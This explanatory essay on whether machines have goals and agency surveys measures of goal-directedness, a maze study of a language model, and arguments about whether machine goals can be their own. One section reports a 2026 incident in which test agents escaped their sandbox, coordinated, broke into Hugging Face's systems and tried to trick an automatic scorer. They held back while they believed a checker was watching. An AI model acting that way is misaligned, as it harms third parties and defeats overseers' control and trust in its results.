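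Suppose we initially think a robot vacuum cleaner is equally likely to be a device or an agent, and then see it find its way around the furniture to its charger. If that route has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the device explanations and 1 in 50 under the agent explanations, the robot is now 20 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The probability that it is an agent rises from 50% to about 95%. The robot runs a program in either case, and calling it an agent means only that a goal explains its movements better than a plain rule does.

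In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If somebody swaps a thermostat's wires so that its signal for heat turns on the cooling, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. A person who finds the hot and cold taps reversed passes, because they soon learn to use the other tap.

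The result can depend on what we count as part of the system. If the wires were swapped, a network whose weights no longer change might go on sending the wrong signal, but it would learn to send the right one if we trained it again. The network might therefore fail the test on its own but pass if we count its training as part of the system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out two other limits of Kenton's method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It requires somebody to label certain variables by hand, and it only sorts systems into agents and non-agents.

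### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system pursues a goal by how much better than chance the goal predicts the system's choices. They don't assume that an agent with a goal always acts perfectly, because a single mistake would then rule the goal out. Instead, they consider every level of success the agent could have and model each with the most random behaviour that achieves it, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The score comes from the model that best fits the system's actual behaviour.

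Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, and that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The most random behaviour for a given level of success chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value and β measures how reliably the mouse pursues that value. If β is ln 3, or about 1.1, the mouse is 9 times as likely to go to the cheese as away from it, which exactly matches the 90% rate.

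We then take the natural logarithm of the probability that each model gave to what the mouse did, and average it:

- With the cheese goal, the average is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.
- With chance, every choice has a probability of ½, so the average is ln ½ ≈ −0.693.

The goal therefore predicts the mouse about 0.37 nats better than chance. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and 0.69 nats make one bit.) Other mice would score as follows:

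| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

Even a score of 0.37 adds up to strong evidence over repeated trials. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 18 out of 20 trials, that record is almost 1,600 times as likely if the mouse has the goal as if it chooses at random. The score in the last row is high because a mouse that never goes near the cheese clearly isn't choosing at random. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this can make the scores for avoidance negative.

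The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff, in a wind that sometimes blew them off course. Agents that made more random moves scored lower. Agents that acted perfectly also scored lower when the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when the program could search for the goal that best fit the agents' behavior, because the agents always headed for the nearest target squares, as if only those mattered.

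Taylor would still have objected to some of the systems that the measure counts as goal-directed. The parity checker always prints the right answer, so it gets the full 0.69 nats for the goal of doing so. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that, under their measure, any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough possible goals. They therefore think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. We have to pick outcomes beyond the system's own actions, and we can miss a goal if we pick the wrong ones.

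The score also covers only the conditions in which we watched the system. If the cheese is always beside a yellow light, we cannot tell whether a mouse is following the light or seeking the cheese unless we separate the two.

### Ability and effort

A low score can also mean that an agent lacks ability. A mouse with a blocked nose may want the cheese and still go the wrong way. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from goal-directedness. They gave language models tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. From smaller subtasks, they estimated what each model could do, then worked out how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully.

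Suppose that random behaviour would score 20 points, full use of a model's abilities would score 80, and the model scores 50. It has gained 30 of the 60 points available above random behaviour, so we could call it 50% goal-directed. A weaker model that scores 40 points, the most it can, would be 100% goal-directed despite its lower score.

Everitt and colleagues found that most models did not make full use of their abilities. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent from task to task and differed from its performance. Prompts meant to motivate it made only a moderate difference. Newer models may well have different scores, but the distinction still holds. A system can gain abilities without using more of them towards its goal, so a long list of tasks that it can do doesn't show how hard it will pursue any of them. (The goals here came from the researchers, and whether such a goal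 can be a machine's own is a separate question.)

### Why a competent agent needs a model of its world

Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent competent enough at many multi-step goals must contain a model of its surroundings. They make these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.
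- The world's rules may involve chance, but they never change. The agent has at least two possible actions.
- The agent accepts any goal from a large family of goals with up to n steps. For every one of them, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and we don't know how often. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times, or press it ten times and have the door open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent agent picks the more likely one.

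If the door opens with a probability of 0.3, then "at most 2" has a probability of 38% and "at most 3" has a probability of 65%, so the agent will choose "more than" when k is 2 and "at most" when k is 3. Just by watching the agent switch, we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. With 100 presses, the switch comes when k is 30, and the estimate is more precise. By repeating this for every state, action and result, we can recover the rules of the agent's whole world. The possible error shrinks as the goals get longer and as the agent gets more competent. Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals.

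"Contain" here means only that we can calculate the rules from the agent's choices. The agent needn't consult anything like a map. A giant table listing the right action for every goal would contain a model in the same sense. The agent also gets its goals from outside, so the theorem doesn't show that it wants anything.

The theorem does help with the earlier dispute about whether coping with the world requires a model of it. In a world that meets the theorem's assumptions, nothing can be reliably good at long tasks without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that real life doesn't meet the assumption that the rules never change.

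### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, moving one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so it never had to explore. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open to maze-like. The researchers made 10 grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model 10 times on each grid. They stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route.

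In the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79% in the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves in mazes were wrong. Rotating the grids, reflecting them, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions or layouts.

They also added keys to some grids, and explained the symbols for keys and doors in the prompt:

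| Grid | Use of the key | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that collected the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | necessary | 100% | 100% |
| No door | none | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | none | 71.4% | 67.3% |

In the grids with a useless key and no door, three quarters of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. In the grids with two routes, the key may have hindered the model somewhat, because the model reached the goal in 75.5% of runs when the researchers removed the key.

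Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal activity, like those in the Othello experiments. Their better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids. The model seems to form a rough map that is most accurate about the things most important for its task.

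The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on its own map, as reconstructed by the probe. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. They take this to mean that many failures come from a poor map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid a little better than the reconstructed one.

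The researchers used another probe to read the model's plans from its internal activity. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probe predicted its next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. Longer plans were easier to predict from the activity before the reasoning, but even then the probe got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The reconstructed map also became less accurate after the reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the general layout to representing the immediate choice.

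The weakest part of the study is the link between the map and the moves. GPT-OSS-20B has a map of sorts, but nobody has shown that it uses the map to choose its moves. In the Othello experiments, changing the model's internal board changed its predictions. But when Arghal and colleagues altered GPT-OSS-20B's activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Altering a single layer at the kind of place where the probes had found the map had no effect.

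### Two readings of the useless key

Someone who thinks a language model only executes algorithms can cite the useless key as support. Many texts about games link keys with progress, so a model trained on them drifts towards keys. On this reading, the model was only ever continuing familiar patterns, and it looks as if it is trying to reach the goal square because those patterns usually lead there. The pattern becomes visible when the key is useless, because the model moves towards the key even though doing so doesn't help it reach the square.

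The other side can point out that the model left the key alone in 83% of those runs and almost always reached the goal. People also pick up useless keys in video games, because keys usually matter there, and nobody concludes that the players have no goals. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training.

An association could be how a network implements a goal, so both sides may be right about the mechanism. But they should expect different behaviour in new situations. If the model has a goal of collecting keys, it should take a longer route to get one, or find its way around a wall that blocks one. If it only has a habit, it should drift towards nearby keys and give up when something is in the way.

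The grids with two routes suggest that the model pursues keys only weakly. If we treat the route as a choice between two options and assume that the model would otherwise have no preference, the goal of getting a key predicts its choices only about 0.06 nats better than chance. The goal of reaching the target square is a much better predictor, because it works in rotated grids, around new walls, and when a locked door makes the model go somewhere else first.

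The locked door is the study's best evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but it isn't decisive, because opening a door is the most familiar use of a key. Doors that opened with something unexpected, such as a spoon, would have been a stronger test.

### Does the mouse want cheese or food?

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Some of their arguments rely on odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, and nobody can tell a cheese-seeking mouse from a wandering one. The formal score is 0, but this doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. They accept that Everitt's method of allowing for ability might deal with cases like this.

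Their objection about detail is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may or may not settle for cream cheese, or for cheese tomorrow. All these goals predict the same path through the maze. An experimenter can rule some of them out by changing the cheese, but finer distinctions will always remain.

They also object that the formal measures leave out other agents. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walked away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the best response depends on which. Each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of options.

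Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help much in identifying its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states, and a mouse can seek cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a probe to identify each network's task from its weights. The probe did no better than guessing, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. But sorting points into two groups is a strange example of a goal, and failing to read it from raw weights doesn't show that it can't be read another way. Researchers in the maze study recovered a good deal from a model's activity while it was working.

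Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the model that someone uses to describe it. They seem to be right, and MacDermott and colleagues say something similar when they call their score a measure of evidence. The score isn't therefore arbitrary, because although we choose to ask about cheese, the mouse's behaviour determines whether the score is 0.37 or 0. Their point also applies to real mice as much as to machines, so it gives no reason to think that living things have goals and programs don't.

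They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour arises among many interacting agents in a realistic simulation than assign scores to goals. In July 2026 something similar happened by accident, outside a simulation.

### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

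Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

METR had an AI system sort the motives that 100 of the agents gave for joining. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail:

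| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automatic scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, saying that the agents wanted to "cheat by finding the solutions online". Unlike the mouse's possible goals of cheese and food, these two goals predict different behavior. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers they needed to submit, but held back because they expected a checker to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had got in the wrong way. Agents that wanted only the answers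 would have had no reason to continue, so the actual agents' persistence fits METR's account better.

There was no such checker, and METR believes that the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers. This mistake helps show whether "goal" explains more than "program". Everything the agents did was the execution of programs, and a complete record of the arithmetic would in principle account for all of it. But calling them programs doesn't explain why they didn't submit their answers on the first day, or predict what would have led them to submit, because the arithmetic would have been of the same kind either way. If we say that they wanted a passing score and wrongly believed in the checker, we can explain why they didn't submit, and predict that they would have if somebody had convinced them that nobody was checking.

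OpenAI also explains that training reinforced the behaviour by sometimes rewarding models for getting around a task instead of doing it as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. This explanation is compatible with ascribing a goal to the models, just as mice still look for food even though evolution explains why they do.

The goal of passing its own task doesn't explain everything each agent did, though. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the others. Some of them had concluded that they had already lost their chance to pass, so they had little to lose. Others wrote about helping their peers. OpenAI believes the cooperation came from training in which models worked together through an official tool. As with the useless key, a tendency from training seems to have competed with the assigned task.

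According to METR's evidence from August, the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, but such doubts very rarely stopped the agents. These findings are evidence against Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which makes sense only if what the agents pursued can differ from what the testers asked for.

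The written reasoning may not show everything that drove the agents, and it is hard to say how firmly they held to their goal. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems during these tests can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the goal was narrower than "pass the test by any means" and depended heavily on the conditions the agents ran in.

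## Whether a machine's goals can be its own, from 2022

Even if a goal explains a machine's behaviour well, the goal may be someone else's. A chess program aims to win, but its programmers chose that aim, and losing doesn't harm the program. A machine's own goals would be ones it had for its own sake and didn't merely receive from a designer or user. A critic who thinks machines can't have such goals can accept almost any claim about what machines can do and still deny that they are agents.

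The most detailed argument for this view comes from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued that living things can set their own goals but algorithms can't. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger based the argument on three differences between organisms and algorithms. He concluded that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even in a robot's body. He expected artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

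Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, along with six other abilities such as reasoning, learning and common sense. His conclusion about general intelligence therefore depends partly on this definition, since a system could be broadly competent or learn new tasks efficiently without setting its own goals. His claim about the goals themselves doesn't depend on it.

### What the sugar is for

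The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming fairly straight for about a second, tumbling on the spot, and swimming off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it travels further towards sugar than away from it. Gradient descent reduces a program's error, which engineers call its loss, in a similar way.

Jaeger's first difference is that the bacterium uses the sugar as fuel and raw material for making its own parts, including the motors it swims with. These parts depend on each other in a circle. Chemical reactions produce proteins and other large molecules, the conditions inside the cell let the proteins fold into working shapes, and a membrane built from such molecules keeps those conditions steady. Biologists call a system that makes itself in this way *autopoietic*. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up fuel, but it isn't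 autopoietic because it doesn't make its own wick.

A bacterium dies if it stops making itself. Jaeger therefore considers staying alive its primary goal, one that nobody gave it, and sugar matters to it because of that goal. He thinks nothing matters to a program in this way.

Reversing both examples shows what he means. The one-weight program that learned to triple a number started with a squared error of 16. If we change one sign in its training rule, the program raises the error instead of lowering it. After two steps the error is about 61, and the program runs as smoothly as before. A bacterium that always swam away from its food would soon run out of energy to swim.

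Jaeger adds that people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how well it works. This contrast with organisms is less sharp, because laboratories freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it.

Saying that the bacterium "sets its own goals" also overstates what it does, because it never chose to seek sugar. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, because its receptors respond to them. The bacterium follows a signal, which usually leads to food because bacteria with useful receptors left more descendants.

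An engineer's loss function is also a signal that usually leads to something useful, but the engineer is the one who benefits. Jaeger's first difference is more convincing as a claim about who benefits from reaching the goal than about who set it.

### Genes that encode their own readers

The second difference is that computers separate software from hardware and organisms don't. In a cell, enzymes read the genes, and the genes encode those enzymes. For a Turing machine to work like this, its tape would have to produce the scanner that reads it. The genes also don't specify everything, since a protein folds into shape by physical processes that need the conditions inside a working cell.

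According to Jaeger, a program can therefore reach the physical world only through its users or through sensors and motors that somebody else provides, whereas a bacterium makes its own receptors and motors.

Biologists have partly separated the genetic "software" from the cell. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterial genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell's descendants took on the traits encoded in the new genome. But the team still needed a living cell to read the genome, which supports Jaeger's point that genes do nothing without the machinery they help to make.

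It is harder to see why any of this should matter for goals. A person with a pacemaker relies on factory-made hardware, but their goals are still their own. Jaeger could answer that the rest of the person's body still makes itself. That seems reasonable, but it means the second difference matters mainly because of the first.

He thinks a machine could overcome the limitation only by generating its own hardware for its own goals. That would take an architecture nobody yet knows how to design, computing without the usual separation, and much more adaptable materials.

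### Large and small worlds

Jaeger takes the terms for his third difference from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, somebody has defined every possible problem in advance, as in chess. Jaeger places every algorithm in such a world, which consists of its code, data and the machine it runs on. Organisms live in a *large world*, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they must work out what the problem is before they can solve it.

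He argues that no algorithm can do this, because deciding where to search for a solution leads to much the same regress about relevance that Dreyfus described.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman made a similar argument about the uses of objects. An engine block is part of a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. They held that nobody can list all such uses in advance, so an algorithm can't deduce a new one from a stored list of the block's properties, though an organism that needs to open a coconut may just notice one.

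The bacterium is a poor example of this ability, though Jaeger uses it as one. He says that even the simplest organism can deal with the problem of relevance, because a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins. But it does so with a few kinds of inherited receptor. If inherited receptors count as a solution, the features that a neural network learns in training should count too. If the receptors don't count, the bacterium hasn't solved the problem either.

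Jaeger's claim that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from the algorithm also fits recent systems badly. GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are a small world only for the people who designed them. Jaeger could point out that the testers told Astra to win, so the final goal still came from people.

### Sub-goals within somebody else's aim

Some philosophers think that this origin is enough to settle the matter. The sceptics described in *Machine Intentions* ask how an artefact could ever act of its own accord when its design completely determines its purpose. The Australian philosopher Tom Cochrane thinks the question of whether AI systems have minds and goals of their own is much simpler than it seems, as tportal's *Filozof* (2026) reports. He set out his argument in The Conversation in November 2026, and ACS, Australia's professional association for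 computing, republished it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every mental state, such as a thought or a perception, is about something.
2. Thinking of something or perceiving it is a task, and a task needs a goal.
3. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own.
4. AI agents develop sub-goals, but these have meaning only within aims that people set.
5. Genuine agents have goals because they care about things. Caring grows out of the processes that keep a living body going, and AI agents have no such processes.
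6. So AI agents have no mental states, and therefore no conscious ones.

Cochrane illustrates the fourth step with football. Running past a defender makes sense because the player wants to score, and scoring makes sense because the player wants to play football. Without the larger goal of playing football, the player would just be moving about.

But a professional player may follow the manager's plan in every detail, so that each run serves someone else's aim. The player still has their own goals, because they follow the plan to get something they care about, such as money or winning. The fourth step therefore isn't enough to show that AI agents have no goals of their own, and Cochrane also needs the fifth.

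The fifth step depends on what "care" means. If it means having feelings, Cochrane is assuming that AI agents feel nothing, which is close to what he wants to prove. If it means that an agent's activity serves to keep it alive, the argument comes back to Jaeger's first difference.

The fourth step also assumes that people set a system's final aims. Training can produce aims that nobody asked for, such as tricking a scorer. In their book *The Emergent Mind*, Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland say only that the goals organising an AI system's behaviour belong "largely" to its designers, who choose the training data and the rewards. (Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes the passage.)

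Still, a machine can pursue an aim that no person chose without that aim being its own. The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws this distinction in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), where he holds that today's systems lack such purposes even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want from them.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* proposes a practical test: whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. The article treats the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as obedience to an assigned goal, although it also mentions that a minority of the agents refused to take part and called it "unethical". By this test, the ones that refused seem to have real agency, unless the values they appealed to weren't their own. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so a refusal alone proves little, and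 we would still need a way to tell whose values led to it.

### Goals from evolution, breeders and parents

If a goal that came from outside could never be one's own, people would have hardly any goals of their own. Their hunger and fear come from evolution, and much of the rest comes from their families and schools, often including a religion or an idea of a good career.

Critics can reply that an engineer has purposes to impose, whereas evolution has none. But breeders have purposes too. Shepherds, for their own reasons, bred border collies to herd sheep, yet the dogs themselves seem to want to herd, and a collie without sheep may try to herd children.

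An even closer comparison is *E. coli*, which genetic engineers have made produce human insulin since 1978. Making insulin uses up the bacterium's energy and does nothing for it, but the bacterium still takes in sugar to keep itself alive. One organism can therefore have both a purpose that its designers imposed and, if Jaeger is right, a goal of its own.

Jaeger and Cochrane could accept both examples, because the dog and the bacterium are alive. But their objection would then be that the machine is not alive, and it would no longer matter that its goals came from outside.

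We might instead judge whether a goal is someone's own by how they treat it now. Suppose parents make their daughter practise the violin. If she stops as soon as they stop asking, the goal was theirs, but if she goes on for years, gives up other things for it and would object to losing it, the goal has become hers even though it came from them.

By this standard, a goal that a chatbot gets from a prompt is hardly its own, because a new prompt can replace it. Suri and McClelland point out that people have brain systems that let a goal shape what they do, sometimes for a decade or more. A chatbot may not keep even a simple fact that long. If a user says that Jane's sister Mary has a new baby named Allen, the chatbot can work out that Jane is Allen's aunt, but it keeps no record of this after the conversation ends unless the information is saved in an outside store.

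Tendencies from training last longer than prompts, so they are better candidates for a system's own goals. Suri thinks engineers could someday build proper goal systems into AI, cautiously and with guardrails. If he is right, today's machines lack a particular kind of mechanism, and they wouldn't have to be alive to have it.

### Whether having goals requires staying alive

The best reason to tie goals to self-maintenance is that it provides a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer. Running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, while a machine that triples numbers with an error of 61 has failed only by the standard of somebody who wants them tripled. This difference matters to the worry that a machine's goals exist only in an observer's interpretation.

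Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "autonomous". It can mean that a system maintains itself or that it acts without supervision. An AI agent that works alone for a week is autonomous in the second sense, but this is not evidence that it maintains itself.

But some human goals work against self-maintenance. People go on hunger strike, and some die to save strangers. Jaeger says that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit relatives or others of their species, as we would expect from evolution. He treats suicide as a rare exception that takes considerable effort.

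These replies may explain how creatures that will die for a cause evolved from creatures that only tried to survive. But they don't show that a hunger striker's cause is any less her own than her hunger is. If a goal can be her own even though pursuing it destroys her body, then what makes a goal her own can't be that it keeps her body alive.

A defender of Jaeger could say that only a being that started with a body to maintain could acquire such a cause. Animals may well have come to have goals this way, but to exclude machines, the defender would also have to show that there is no other way to acquire goals.

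Shea says that AI systems could develop purposes of their own and that there are "tiny hints" of this already, though so far only living things have them. He also thinks people can instead choose to build increasingly powerful tools that never become sources of purpose themselves. Cochrane allows that an artificial form of life might one day have goals and even consciousness.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

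Jaeger accepts that algorithms can imitate self-production to some extent. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns on a grid that reproduce themselves, and some formal languages let a running program change its own rules. But people designed both for the purpose. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-replicating programs would arise if nobody wrote them.

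In their main experiment, they filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing, so an average program contained two or three instructions in no useful order. The computer then repeated these steps:

- It picked two programs at random and joined them end to end.
- It ran the joined program for a limited number of steps.
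- It cut the result in half and put both halves back.

The instructions and the data they worked on were the same bytes, so a running program could rewrite itself or its partner. The researchers didn't score the programs or reward any of them for copying.

In about 40% of runs, self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds. Such a program can be a short loop that copies itself into the partner's half one byte at a time. If the copies double every round, a single replicator can become 131,072 copies in 17 rounds, enough to fill the whole memory. The researchers could detect a takeover by compressing the memory, because a file full of copies compresses much better than random bytes.

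In some versions of the experiment, the computer also changed a few bytes at random, similar to mutation. Replicators also arose without these changes, because the programs were already rewriting each other.

Jaeger says algorithms work towards target functions that somebody else provides. The experiment is a counterexample, at least if "target function" means a score to improve, because the replicators had no such score. They spread because each copy could make more copies.

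Someone who shares Jaeger's view can answer that everything else came from outside. The researchers supplied the language, which included instructions for copying a byte, and the procedure for pairing and running the programs. The computer ran them, and people supplied its electricity and repairs. In one very minimal language the researchers tried, replicators were possible but never appeared, so the result depends on the rules people choose.

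A living thing can depend on outside help and still maintain itself. A tapeworm, for example, has no gut and relies on its host to digest its food, but it builds and repairs its body from what it absorbs. A replicator only copies its bytes, and it can't repair itself if a stray change breaks it. The experiment therefore produced self-replication without a designer, but not self-maintenance. There is also little reason to think the replicators have goals, since nothing suggests that they try another method when copying fails.

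A future AI agent might come closer to self-maintenance if it had to earn money to keep running, paying for its own electricity and hiring technicians to replace its failing chips. It would depend on people's work, but so does anyone who buys food and sees a doctor. Jaeger could still object that the agent doesn't make its chips out of its own software, but he would have trouble explaining why buying electricity to keep running is so different from swimming towards sugar.

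### Agency as a social relation

In all these arguments, whether a system has agency depends on what is inside it or how it keeps itself going. Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject this starting point in *Agents Without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that emerges when people interact and hold each other to account, not a property we could find or measure in an individual. In their view, agency can therefore vary with the observer and the law.

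They also point out that companies may gain from calling an AI model an agent, because blame can shift from the company to the model if the public accepts the description. For example, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. In the resulting case, decided in Canada in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

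Timaite and Castelle explain well why a dispute over responsibility can't be settled just by examining a neural network. Their view is less convincing as an account of whether anything has goals of its own. A castaway with nobody to answer to still wants to be rescued. A slaveholding society may refuse to treat an enslaved person as an agent, but it is wrong, and that person still has goals. Timaite and Castelle could reply that they are describing how people come to count as agents, not what those people want.

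Cochrane says that whatever an AI agent does is really people acting indirectly, and that those people are responsible for the outcome. Social Europe's article also places responsibility on people, on the ground that the systems can't originate goals. But people can be responsible for what a machine does even if its goals are its own. When a dog bites someone, the law may hold its owner responsible even if the dog wanted to bite.

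## Whether a machine can act voluntarily, from Turing's 1951 broadcast to 2026

Having a goal of one's own isn't enough for voluntary action. A sleepwalker who heads for the fridge may be acting on their own hunger, but they didn't choose to get up and can't decide to go back to bed.

A voluntary action is one that an agent chooses and controls, unlike a reflex or a compelled movement. If someone's foot knocks over a vase, they may have kicked it in anger, a doctor may have tapped their knee, or they may have been sleepwalking. The foot could move the same way each time, but only the angry kick is voluntary. The capacity to act voluntarily is usually called free will, though some philosophers use that term for something more demanding.

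List observes that judges make the same distinction when they treat a planned crime differently from harm that a sleepwalker causes. They don't ask whether the accused could have broken the laws of nature or chosen their whole character, because nobody could, and that test would excuse everybody.

### Turing's roulette wheel

In his May 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing noted that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a computer's program completely determines what it does. He saw two ways to reconcile these. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, so people lack it too. Or people may have free will that their behaviour doesn't reveal, in which case even a machine that imitated them perfectly would be "a mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between the two.

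Turing left out compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every event. For a compatibilist, free will is real and depends on how a decision comes about, which researchers can investigate in a machine as well as in a person.

Turing thought a machine that imitates a brain has to look as if it has free will, whichever answer is right. Engineers could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at unpredictable moments. But he didn't think they needed to, because it is easy to build a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it is built. Most chatbots now work roughly like this, picking each token using numbers that look random but usually come from a fixed formula.

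Some physicists had hoped that quantum chance would allow for free will. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts how Arthur Eddington announced in 1928 that quantum theory had removed science's objection to free will, and how Arthur Compton suggested that the brain might amplify tiny quantum fluctuations into decisions. Both later backed away from these views.

Suppose a delivery robot always waits at the kerb when a car is coming, and its engineers add a piece of radium that reverses its decision one time in ten. Nothing now determines what the robot will do, and it could do otherwise. But it rolls out in front of one car in ten, for no reason connected with its goals, so it has less control than before. Lloyd similarly argues that people who toss a coin because they can't make up their minds aren't making the decision themselves.

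The philosopher Robert Kane proposed a better role for chance. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Even if her choice is undetermined, she will act for a reason of her own whichever option she chooses. Kane's example shows that chance needn't destroy control, but it isn't clear that chance adds any. The example also gives no reason to exclude machines, since a program could be equally divided between two options that each serve one of its goals.

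Turing agreed that a random element wouldn't solve the main problem of programming a machine to think. He returned to Lovelace's remark and compared programmers who can't foresee the results of their orders with gardeners who don't understand how seeds germinate.

### McCarthy's deterministic choosers

John McCarthy, one of the two researchers who described the frame problem, thought that choosing was a particular kind of computation. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides it into two parts. One part lists the actions that the agent could take and works out roughly what each would lead to. The other picks the action whose result the agent prefers, and the agent does it. If Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when the agent does a in situation s, the rule for two actions is:

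Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who can do A₁ and end up with $2 million or do A₂ and end up with $1 million. He always prefers more money, so he does A₁. Anyone who knows the rule and his preference can deduce this in advance. But his decision procedure still has to treat A₂ as something he can do, because it compares the outcomes of both actions, even though only one of them will happen.

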